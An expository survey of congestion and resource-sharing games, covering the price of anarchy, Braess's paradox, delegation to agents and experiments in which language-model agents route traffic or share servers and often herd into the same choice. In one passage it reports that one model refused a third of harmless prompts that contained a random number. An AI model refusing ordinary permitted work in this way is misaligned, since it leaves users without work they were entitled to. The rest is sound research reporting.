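Widening roads is less effective, because it doesn't shorten the trip on an empty road. The same argument shows only that doubling every road's width keeps selfish drivers' total travel time within twice the original optimum. Building a new road can even slow everyone down, an effect called Braess's paradox.

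### Giving the group some weight

Agents can also partly account for the harm they cause. If Pigou's drivers each counted half of the delay they caused others, 667 would take the narrow road and the total would be 778 minutes. This would eliminate 222 of the 250 avoidable minutes.

Bonifaci and colleagues report Chen and Kempe's result that if every agent gives the group the same weight w, the price of anarchy is at most 1/w on any network, for a broad class of delay functions. If a fixed share of agents stays entirely selfish, the price of anarchy has no upper bound, whatever the others do, so slight consideration from every agent gives a better worst-case guarantee than strong consideration from only some.

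Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, apply the idea to agents built on language models that share, for example, a limit on calls to a tool. Each of n agents chooses how much to demand, and the total is X. If X exceeds the capacity C, the system loses β for each unit of excess, where β is more than 1, and the agents share this loss equally:

agent's reward = own demand − (β/n) · (excess of X over C)

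When the system is overloaded, one more unit of demand gains the agent 1 − β/n but changes the average reward by (1 − β)/n. Selfish agents therefore keep increasing their demand whenever β is less than n. Now let each agent give weight λ to the average reward and 1 − λ to its own. It stops increasing its demand if

(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n ≤ 0, or λ ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1)

For five agents, the threshold is 0.85 with β = 1.6 and 0.5 with β = 3. Below the threshold, the weight has no effect on an overloaded system, because the rewards are linear and each agent still does best by taking as much as it can. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, the effect changes gradually with the weight.

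By this formula, large groups need almost complete altruism (the threshold is 0.994 for 100 agents with β = 1.6), mostly because the average divides the group's loss by n. If the agents gave weight λ to the total reward instead of the average, the threshold would be (n − β)/(β(n − 1)), or about 0.62. A designer who copies a weight from another system should therefore check which measure of group welfare it applied to.

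Mumcu and Yilmaz also ran simulations with five small language models, in which overload fell sharply as λ approached 0.85. They tested β = 3 on one of the models, and overload fell at a much lower λ. The models only proposed demands, and a formula scored them and picked one. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model would follow a written instruction to consider the group.

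### Owners and their agents

People often hand a goal to a software agent, which then deals with other people's agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the ways this can go wrong. In its example, two autonomous cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to the car, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront.

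Suppose first that the passengers value the roads exactly as the cars do. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the total is 3 + 3 = 6. One car on each road would give 8. This loss of 2 comes from conflicting goals, even though both cars serve their passengers perfectly.

Agents can also choose badly. If both cars miscalculate and take the seafront, the total is 0. A single mistake would raise the total to 8, but the passenger in the mistaken car would get 2 instead of 3.

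Now suppose that passenger 1 values the seafront at 6 and the motorway at 2, but its car still has the original goal. Both cars take the motorway, and the passengers get −1 and 3. A car with the right goal would have taken the seafront, and each passenger would have got 6. The whole loss comes from misalignment between one car and its passenger:

| Source of the loss | Roads taken | Passengers' total | Best possible total |
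|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Both motorway | 6 | 8 |
| Poor choices as well | Both seafront | 0 | 8 |
| One misaligned car | Both motorway | 2 | 12 |

Sourbut and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

owners' loss ≤ M + r · [(W₀ − W₁) + (1 − c)(W* − W₀)] + R

M measures how far the agents' goals differ from their owners'. W* is the agents' highest possible welfare, W₀ is their welfare at the worst equilibrium, and W₁ is the lowest welfare they can have when they make mistakes of a given size. W₀ − W₁ is the possible loss from those mistakes, and W* − W₀ is the loss that the price of anarchy expresses as a ratio. The number c, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agents overcome that loss by cooperating, and r converts the agents' scores into their owners'.

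The last term, R, arises partly because agents may weigh the owners unequally. If two cooperating agents maximise the sum of their scores, and one measures its score in cents and the other in dollars, the first owner's interests get a hundred times as much weight. Both agents can be perfectly aligned with their owners and still choose an outcome that is poor for the owners as a group.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any size of mistake, however small, some game has an ideal equilibrium, yet agents that make mistakes of that size can end up close to the worst possible outcome. In many games, such mistakes do less harm. In simulations of small random games, owners did better as agents became more aligned or more capable, and alignment mattered more.

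An operator can estimate alignment by comparing the scores of agents and owners on the outcomes it has seen. Capability is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the agents could have achieved instead. Sourbut and colleagues suggest observing agents alone and together.

Owners may not be able to see what their agents do. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that a supervising program has the same difficulty with the language-model agents it gives tasks to. They recommend remedies from economics, such as better monitoring and rewards that depend on results. In their gold-mine example, a bonus for finding gold raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433, because it makes hard work worthwhile for the employee. This calculation assumes the agent responds to pay, so a designer would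 have to test whether a language model responds to anything comparable.

### Owners who mislead their own agents

An owner can also gain by deliberately giving its agent the wrong goal. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study owners who each report their costs or values to a no-regret learner, which then plays repeatedly against the other owners' learners. The learner does well against the choices the other agents make, but it does not account for its own influence on those choices. An owner who understands this influence can exploit it by misreporting its costs or values.

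In one example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. The results depend on the cost that each firm reports to its agent:

| Reported costs | Quantities | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1/2 (true) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

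If only firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more and the other agent responds by producing less. Firm 1 then earns the same profit as if it had committed to a quantity first, like the delivery firm that routes its vehicles before its rival. But firm 2 has the same incentive. In equilibrium, both owners report a cost of 2/5, and each earns less than if both had reported truthfully. Their combined profit falls from 89 to 64 per cent of the most they could earn together, although buyers benefit from the lower price.

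The effect of misreporting depends on the game. Kolumbus and Nisan give another example in which it leaves both owners better off. In a class of two-player games where the players' interests are opposed, owners often misreport at equilibrium but get the same payoffs as they would by reporting honestly. They also report that the usual advice for auctions reverses when no-regret learners bid for the owners. In a second-price auction, where bidding one's true value is normally best, owners gain by misstating their values to their agents. In a first-price auction, where bidders normally bid below their values, owners do best to tell their agents the truth.

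A bound on the price of anarchy between agents therefore applies to the goals their owners give them, which may differ from the owners' real goals. Firm 1's agent would count as misaligned by Sourbut and colleagues' measure, yet it earns its owner more than an agent pursuing the owner's real goal would. A platform that notices a gap between owners' interests and their agents' goals should check whether the owners created it deliberately, because better alignment tools would not remove the owners' reason for creating it.

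## Simulations and experiments on route choice

Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip longer, even if the amount of traffic stays the same. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested whether people behave in the way that produces this effect, now called Braess's paradox. They had groups of 18 students repeatedly choose routes for money.

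Each student travels from O to D through either A or B. The roads from O to A and from B to D each cost a student 10 points for every student on them. The roads from A to D and from O to B each cost 210 points regardless of traffic. At equilibrium, nine students take each route, and each student's trip costs 90 + 210 = 300 points.

Now suppose a free link opens from A to B. A driver can then use both of the roads that get crowded and neither of the fixed-cost ones. A crowded road costs at most 180, with all 18 drivers on it, and a fixed-cost road costs 210, so the new route is the best choice whatever the others do. But when everyone takes it, each driver pays 180 + 180 = 360. A driver who alone went back to an old route would pay 180 + 210 = 390. The equilibrium total is 6,480, while a planner who sent only two to four drivers over the link could reduce it to 5,360, so the price of anarchy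 is about 1.21.

In the experiment, six groups each played 40 rounds on a network with the link and 40 on one without it. Three groups started with the link and three without, but the order made no difference. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) reports that by the last round with the link, every player in all six groups was using it, although this halved their earnings from 120 points per round to 60. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) reports that convergence was slow and traffic kept fluctuating for many rounds.

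Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan and also asked which network they preferred. Before trying the link, 83 of them wanted it. After 40 rounds with it, only 10 did, and all 144 had earned less than before. They had learned that the link was harmful, but none could gain by avoiding it alone. When the researchers removed it, earnings returned to their earlier level.

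The paradox also occurs in a less transparent setting. Gisches and Rapoport added two links to a network with four routes, which raised the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240. In half of the groups, drivers saw everyone's choices after each round. In the other half, they saw only how many drivers had used the same roads. Route choices approached the equilibrium in both cases.

### Language models on the same roads

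Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, replaced the 18 students with 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. GPT-4o keeps no memory between calls, so every prompt has to describe the earlier rounds. The researchers varied this description in three ways. It included either the full transcript of the agent's earlier exchanges or a short summary, either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and either the agent's earnings or its regret in each round. Regret is how much more the agent could have earned on the best route.

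The table gives the average number of agents, out of 18, that used the link:

| What the agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Earnings, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The students in the original experiment averaged 14.8, and simulated no-regret learners using multiplicative weights averaged 13.9. The same model could be much further from equilibrium than people or much closer to it, depending on how the prompt described past rounds. Regret helped because the link is always the best choice in this game, so an agent that avoided it saw in every round that it had lost points.

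With the link, agents closer to equilibrium generally earned less, because that equilibrium is a bad one. Without the link, the equilibrium is optimal, and better descriptions raised earnings. Agents with full transcripts often crowded onto the same route, leaving an average of only about 15 per cent on the other. That split costs each agent about 344 on average, compared with 300 for an even split. Agents with summaries left about 40 per cent on the quieter route, a split that costs each about 304.

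Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' explanations and suspect that full transcripts led the agents to react only to the latest round. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they tested only one model. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 language-model agents chose between two routes for 20 days. They settled quickly, even though they all started on the same route. These agents used their memory of past travel times and were somewhat reluctant to change routes. A designer who tests a language model on a routing problem should therefore give it the same record of past rounds that the deployed agents will see.

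### Learners who start from different places

In Braess's network all the drivers share an origin, so they all lose equally at equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 agents that share a destination, with 100 starting from each of two places. Each agent estimates the cost of every route. After each trip, it moves its estimate for the route it took towards the cost it experienced, and its learning rate determines how far. It usually takes the route with the lowest estimated cost but sometimes tries one at random, less often over time.

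The first network is a two-origin version of Braess's network. The added link raises the total delay at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the optimum stays at 300, so the price of anarchy is 1.33. These totals match the standard form of the paradox, in which each trip has a delay of 1.5 without the link and 2 with it. However, the delay formulas printed in the paper give an equilibrium total of 400 even without the link, so it is unclear which network the agents used.

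When both groups learned at the same rate, the total cost ended up between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. Michailidis and colleagues then made one group learn up to five times as fast as the other, keeping the average rate the same. The total cost hardly changed, but the faster group had consistently shorter trips after the link opened. The gap was widest when the learning rates differed most.

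The second network is a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro, with one group travelling to Central Station from the west of the city and the other from the south-east. Before 2018, western passengers in the model had only one route. The North–South line then gave them a second, and a hypothetical line from the west to Amstel station would add a third. Travel times rise with crowding. At equilibrium, the average costs work out as follows:

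| Network | Total cost | Average from the west | Average from the south-east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 62.0 | 35.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 43.6 | 29.9 |
| With the western line as well | 6,648 | 35.5 | 31.0 |

The price of anarchy is 1 in all three networks, and each new line reduces total travel time at equilibrium and makes trip times more equal. Passengers who have to learn their routes may not get the full benefit. On the first two networks, total travel time eventually fell to the optimum, but this took thousands of rounds when the groups' learning rates were very different. On the second network, western passengers ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium if south-eastern passengers learned faster. On the third, total travel time never reached the optimum under some combinations of learning rates, and in several cases the group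 that learned more slowly had permanently longer trips.

A plausible reason is that fast learners move to an improved route first, so it is already crowded when the others discover it. Michailidis and colleagues use the learning rate to represent money, spare time and access to information, but they assume this link rather than measuring it. The 10,000 rounds of a simulation would take people 27 years at one trip a day, but programs that choose once a second would complete them in less than three hours.

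Learning agents can also affect people who are not learning in the same way. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of the drivers in a simulated city with self-driving cars that learned their routes. The cars' goals ranged from altruistic to malicious, and the effect on other drivers varied greatly with the goal. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) warn that many cars learning routes at the same time may destabilise traffic and lengthen human drivers' trips. They add that there is no accurate model of how people choose routes, so training in simulation cannot be enough.

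### Steering learners with recommendations

An operator who cannot close Braess's link might try to influence the learners instead. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) simulated 100 to 900 learners on a network where trips take 2 units of time at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. In every round, a central program sends each learner a signal, which may be the name of a route, though a colour would work equally well. Each learner keeps a separate set of estimated travel times for each signal and chooses the route with the shortest estimate under the signal it has just received.

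Suppose a learner rates the link route best when it sees red and one of the old routes best when it sees green. The program can send green to move the learner off the link. It can also send red when the link route is crowded, so that the learner has a bad trip and raises its cost estimate for that route. The signals have to change over time, because a learner that always receives the same signal uses only one set of estimates and behaves as if it had received no signal.

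More signals make steering easier, because the desired route is more likely to look best under at least one of them. With 93 signals, the program brought average travel times very close to the optimum. With three, travel times were about the same as without signals. Learners without signals ended up somewhat better off than at equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues describe these learners' play as chaotic, like some of the learning processes above. Random signals gave the worst results.

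The program in these simulations has access to every learner's travel-time estimates, which no real operator would have. Steering also works only while those estimates are wrong, because at the optimum a single driver who switched to the link would need 1 unit of time instead of 1.5. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that no-regret learners could not be steered in this way.

Using signals to reduce delay can also undermine trust. When the signals did name routes, the program that was best at reducing delay often recommended routes that the learners had learned not to take. Carissimo and colleagues call such recommendations manipulative. A less manipulative version, which whenever possible recommended routes that the learners would follow, generally reduced delay less.

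### A warning that kept a road empty

Information can also make traffic much worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 language-model agents commute every day on two identical roads. A road used by n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If half of the commuters take each road, every trip lasts 60 minutes. This is both the optimum and an equilibrium, since a driver who switched would make the other road slower than the one it left. In general, if a share p of the commuters takes one of the roads, the average trip lasts

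60 + 160 · (p − 1/2)² minutes

Tossing coins is also an equilibrium, with an average of 60.8 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 if agents do not randomise, and coin tossing raises the average by about 1 per cent.

Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, with its optional reasoning turned off. The prompt explained the rules, listed the agent's own roads and travel times for the last five days, and asked it to consider how other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues compared four daily broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 days for each:

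| Daily broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 4% | 95 min |

Without a broadcast, almost everyone switched roads every day. In one run, a split of 29 to 21 was enough to start this. All 29 agents on the slower road switched the next day, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. The tip alone divided the agents almost evenly, but adding the warning kept nearly all of them on one road day after day.

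With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need 26.4 minutes and save about 69 minutes. The outcome is therefore far from an equilibrium, but it persisted in all ten runs when the researchers continued them to day 100.

This reasoning could make sense for a single agent, since staying would be the right choice if at least 22 of the other 46 agents on the crowded road were about to switch. But the same warning led almost every agent to stay, so the predicted rush never came and the other road remained nearly empty. The next day's broadcast repeated the tip and the warning. In smaller groups of 20, agents that tried the quieter road and had a fast trip went back to the crowded one the next day.

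The average trip took 1.58 times as long as the optimum. A price of anarchy of 1 did not rule this out, because it describes only equilibria. The guarantee for no-regret learners did not apply either, because an agent could have cut its travel time by more than two thirds by always taking the quieter road. Independent errors would have partly cancelled out across the two roads, but these agents all made the same error.

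### Changing the message and the model

The outcome depended more on the current message than on habit. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times on day 31, at least 96 per cent of the agents immediately chose the emptier road. This moved the jam to that road for a day, but average trips then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. Introducing the warning in runs that had started with travel times had the opposite effect, and no agent chose the quieter road that day.

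Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20 where the rest received travel times, the average trip changed with the number warned as follows:

| Agents warned | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip (min) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

About 70 per cent of the agents who saw travel times chose the quieter road, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw the warning. If 30 per cent of the group receives the warning and the rest see travel times, the agents split roughly evenly between the two roads. An operator could therefore improve the result by sending different messages to identical agents, though it would first have to measure how they react to each message.

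Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip only slightly, from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding the same times to the tip alone lengthened trips from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents then followed the tip. One rewording of the warning did not ease the jam, while another reduced the average trip to 83 minutes.

Conventional simulated drivers would have been a poor guide to how the language-model agents behaved. Ezaki and colleagues also ran a standard model in which drivers usually favour the road they expect to be faster. Publishing travel times made those drivers swing from road to road and raised the average share on the busier road from 56 to 94 per cent. Among the language-model agents, it lowered that share from 98 to 73 per cent. The standard model also cannot represent the warning, so its drivers respond to the tip in the same way with or without it.

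Other language models reacted in the same direction but less strongly. The warning lengthened average trips by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither model got stuck on one road. Both already tended to avoid the recommended road, and the warning made them avoid it more consistently. This increased the lasting imbalance between the roads but reduced the daily swings, so these effects partly cancelled out.

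Reasoning before each choice did not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.4 mini no longer got stuck with low or medium reasoning, and its average trip under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to 70 and 75 minutes, respectively. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in all five runs with the tip alone and all five with the warning, with trips averaging 92 and 90 minutes, respectively. It did not get stuck with reasoning turned off. Reasoning can make an agent think harder about what the others will do, which doesn't help if they all reach the same conclusion.

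Prompting the models to consider other drivers may have encouraged this second-guessing, and the experiment covered only two identical roads. Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether mixing different models in a group prevents the jam. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents sharing servers also fail to use spare capacity.

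### People on the same two roads

People avoided the jam in an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, who recruited 240 participants online and split them into twelve groups of 20. Each group played 40 rounds, and participants earned more for shorter trips. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Their trips averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes respectively, about the same as if all 20 people had chosen their routes by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes under the same two broadcasts.

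The participants differed much more from one another than the agents did. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time, but only 11 of 120 people did. Some people usually followed the recommendation, others usually avoided it, and most kept the same tendency throughout the game. On average, participants took the recommended road 51 per cent of the time. This variety may have kept the roads balanced, although the experiment did not vary it separately. Such variety does not help in Braess's network, where the selfish choice is the same for everyone and people converge on the bad outcome.

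In a second experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, in 24 groups of 20 that all received the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI agents but not how many:

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

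The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to take it without needing to know why it was empty. With 15 agents in the group, people chose it 91 per cent of the time. When people were asked afterwards, their average estimate of the share of agents was 63 to 69 per cent, whether the true share was 25 or 75 per cent.

Much of the difference in travel times follows from how many travelers take each road. If 15 agents take one road and 5 people take the other, the trips last 80 and 40 minutes, and the average is 70. The five people can't even out the traffic by themselves, but they each benefit from the agents' mistake. An agent that joined them would cut its trip from 80 to 44 minutes.

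The researchers filled the groups with more people first, so members of different groups joined at different times, which makes it harder to attribute every difference between groups to the number of agents. The gap between people and agents within a group does not depend on comparing groups. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had average trips of less than an hour, but none of the agents did.

The group average can completely hide this gap. With ten agents and ten people, the average trip took 61.9 minutes, about the same as with people alone, but the agents' trips were 9 minutes longer than the people's. If the agents had been travelling for customers, those customers would have lost that time.

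## Experiments with language models sharing limited capacity

Many resources have a hard limit, unlike a road, which each extra driver slows a little. A server, for example, may complete six requests at a time and reject the seventh. The standard model for such resources is the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, each person in a group decides whether to go to the bar without knowing what the others will do. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the bar as enjoyable if attendance stays below a threshold and unpleasant if it is overcrowded. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and overcrowd the bar.

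*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has language-model agents choose whether to go out or stay at home. An agent that goes out scores 10 if fewer than 70 per cent of the agents do so and −2 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home always scores 1. With 100 agents, the group does best if 69 go, for a total of 690 + 31 = 721. This is also an equilibrium, because anyone at home who joined them would be the 70th and score −2. If agents do not randomise, every equilibrium has 69 agents going, so the price of anarchy is 1.

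But nothing determines which 31 agents should stay at home. Suppose they all decide at random with the same probability. This is an equilibrium only if going is worth as much on average as staying at home:

10 · P − 2 · (1 − P) = 1

where P is the chance that an agent who goes finds room. Solving this gives P = 1/4, so the bar is overcrowded on three visits out of four. Everyone averages 1, as if there were no bar, and the total is 100, or 14 per cent of the best. No equilibrium can be worse, since any agent can secure 1 by staying at home. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 if the agents can settle into different roles, but 0.14 if equilibria with randomising agents count too.

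### A server that recovered unnoticed

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, by the researchers who tested the shared traffic warning, describes an experiment with computing jobs. Sixteen agents each have one job and four rounds to complete it. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. If a server receives more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which jobs it completes, and the rejected agents can try again.

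Server B completes two jobs per round. Server A is down for the first two rounds, then recovers and completes six per round. All agents see the same status report, which is two rounds old, so it still lists A as down in both rounds after the recovery. A group that knew the true capacities could complete all 16 jobs, but a group that used only B could complete at most eight. The researchers told each agent to complete its own job and gave none a group objective.

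In one version, groups of GPT-6 Luna agents missed 61 per cent of their deadlines. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A might start out down and could recover once and would then stay up. Missed deadlines fell to 7 per cent. A reminder of similar length about how to read the report only reduced missed deadlines to 52 per cent.

The explanation worked by making agents willing to try server A, which the report listed as down. To isolate this effect, the researchers' code sent every agent to B for the first two rounds, then let the 12 agents with unfinished jobs choose. Without the explanation, none of the 1,152 choices was for A. With the explanation and a more detailed status report, 58 per cent of Luna agents and 99 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A. However, the Haiku groups averaged only 6.1 of the eight jobs possible in that round, compared with 7.5 for Luna,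 because they crowded onto A and left B idle.

Seeing information about other agents' choices could also make agents move together. In a test where both servers worked throughout, the Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A first. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. Jobs finished an average of 1.25 rounds after the first round, compared with 0.83 when the researchers hid the request counts. An ideal split would have averaged 0.5.

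### Nine jobs and one round left

For the main test, code fixed the first three rounds so that nine jobs remained for the last one. All nine agents saw a record showing that one request to A had just succeeded. If m agents now choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

| Agents at A and B | Jobs completed | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Who would gain by moving |
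|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 6 | 67% | – | An agent at A |
| 8 and 1 | 7 | 75% | 100% | An agent at A |
| 7 and 2 | 8 | 86% | 100% | Nobody |
| 6 and 3 | 8 | 100% | 67% | An agent at B |

If all nine agents choose A, each succeeds with probability 6/9, although any one of them could be certain to succeed by moving to B. The only equilibrium in which no agent randomises has seven agents choosing A and two choosing B, and it is optimal. If all the agents randomise in the same way, each chooses A with probability 0.81 in equilibrium, and together they complete 7.29 jobs on average.

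Ezaki and colleagues ran this last round 24 times with each of five models. The table gives the average number of completed jobs, out of a possible eight:

| Model | No success record | Record shared | Record plus a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
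| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

When given the record, four of the models sent nearly every request to A, while Gemini sent 68 per cent of its requests to B, the smaller server. None of the five reached even the 7.29 jobs of the randomised equilibrium.

The nine agents had received the same prompt. A language model turns a prompt into a probability for each possible answer, so all nine had the same probability of choosing A. Even at the best shared probability, 0.74, the agents would complete only 7.40 jobs on average, because the number choosing A would vary by chance. Four of the models chose A with a probability close to 1. Each agent was right to infer from the record that A was working, but the prompt gave none of them a reason to act differently from the rest.

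The prompt left out the fact that only nine agents remained. When this fact was added, Haiku still chose A every time. For Luna, adding it reduced crowding with one status report format and increased crowding with another.

### The same numbers, distributed differently

The private random number in the last column of the table was between 0 and 1. The prompt did not explain its purpose, but Sol used it anyway. In an earlier test, Sol agents with numbers below 0.7 never chose B, while two thirds of those with higher numbers did. Haiku and Luna almost always ignored the number. Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained one, and the researchers counted each refusal as waiting.

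A number could help simply by being in the prompt, or because each agent had a different one. To find out, Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 numbers and used each of them nine times. In one condition all nine members of a group got the same number, and in the other they all got different ones. The two conditions therefore used exactly the same set of prompts, grouped differently:

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
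|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both conditions with numbers, 74 and 73 per cent. But with a common number, agents in the same group mostly chose alike. In 17 of the 24 groups everyone chose A, and in the other seven most agents chose B. The gain from different numbers therefore came entirely from agents in the same group choosing differently.

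Agents that ignored the number needed an explicit rule. When the prompt directed agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule every time and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the count of numbers below 0.22 varies by chance. A partial rule, which directed agents with low numbers to B and left the others free to choose, was less reliable. In one test it raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to B. Reaching eight every time would require a way to assign the jobs, such as a dispatcher that tracks the remaining capacity. Ezaki and colleagues suggest using an AI coordinator but did not test one.

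Crowding onto A does no harm if A can complete all the jobs before the deadline. With six jobs left instead of nine, or two rounds instead of one, Haiku still always chose A and completed every job. Agents that all act alike are therefore not always a problem, so an operator should compare the demand on each server with what it can complete before the deadline.

The size of these effects may vary between sessions. With the same prompt, which omitted the success record, Luna sent 27 per cent of its requests to A in one session and 52 per cent in another.

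### Mixing stronger and weaker models

If copies of one model tend to act alike, using several models might make the agents' choices more varied. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the minority game, a simplified El Farol problem. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides. Those on the less crowded side gain a point, and the others lose one. With 11 agents, the best outcome is a split of six and five, which is also the only kind of equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random.

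They first analyse a simple model. The weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. The stronger agents detect this and choose the other side with probability q. The advantage of the stronger agents disappears when their share of the population reaches

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

For example, if ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, f* is 1/4. Among 100 agents, the 75 weaker ones split 45 to 30 on average and the 25 stronger ones split 5 to 20, so each side has 50 agents. If more than 25 of the agents are stronger, the side they favour becomes crowded and they start to lose.

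In an experiment with 11 agents, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage over the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents the advantage was gone, and with six the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The estimated crossover was at a Pro share of 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the formula predicted, but the prediction had a wide margin of error (0.07 to 0.25). A control in which the stronger agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the experiment is better evidence that the Pro agents moved together than that they detected which way the others leaned. Giving the Pro agents private random numbers did not restore their advantage, because few of their choices followed the numbers.

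Agents that move together make demand less predictable. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for N agents that each request a resource with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices:

variance of demand = N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

If 100 independent agents each make a request half the time, demand typically differs from 50 by about 5. A correlation of only 0.1 between their requests increases this to about 16.5. Using two models helps only if it reduces the correlation across the whole population, and agents running the same model may still act together.

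### Seven small models and a lot of outside code

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents sharing a resource that could serve between one and six of them. An agent scored a point for requesting the resource when there was room or for holding back when there was an overload, and lost a point otherwise. The study compares five levels of sophistication:

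| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each tosses its own coin, weighted so that average demand equals capacity |
| 2 | Identical agents that learn |
| 3 | Different language models, without learning |
| 4 | Different language models that learn |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups |

When capacity was three or less, the coin tosses at level 1 caused the fewest overloads, and levels 4 and 5 caused many more. When capacity was four or more, levels 4 and 5 caused fewer overloads than the coin tosses, and at five or more they almost never overloaded the resource. The crossover was near half the number of agents, and Johnson also found this with 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce, by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of two, but increased it slightly when capacity was plentiful.

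Johnson concludes that diversity and learning are harmful when a resource is scarce and helpful when it is plentiful. But under scarcity, the worst results came at level 2, where the agents learned and were all identical, because all seven could end up in a single herd. Diversity helped among agents that learned and was harmful only compared with independent coin tosses.

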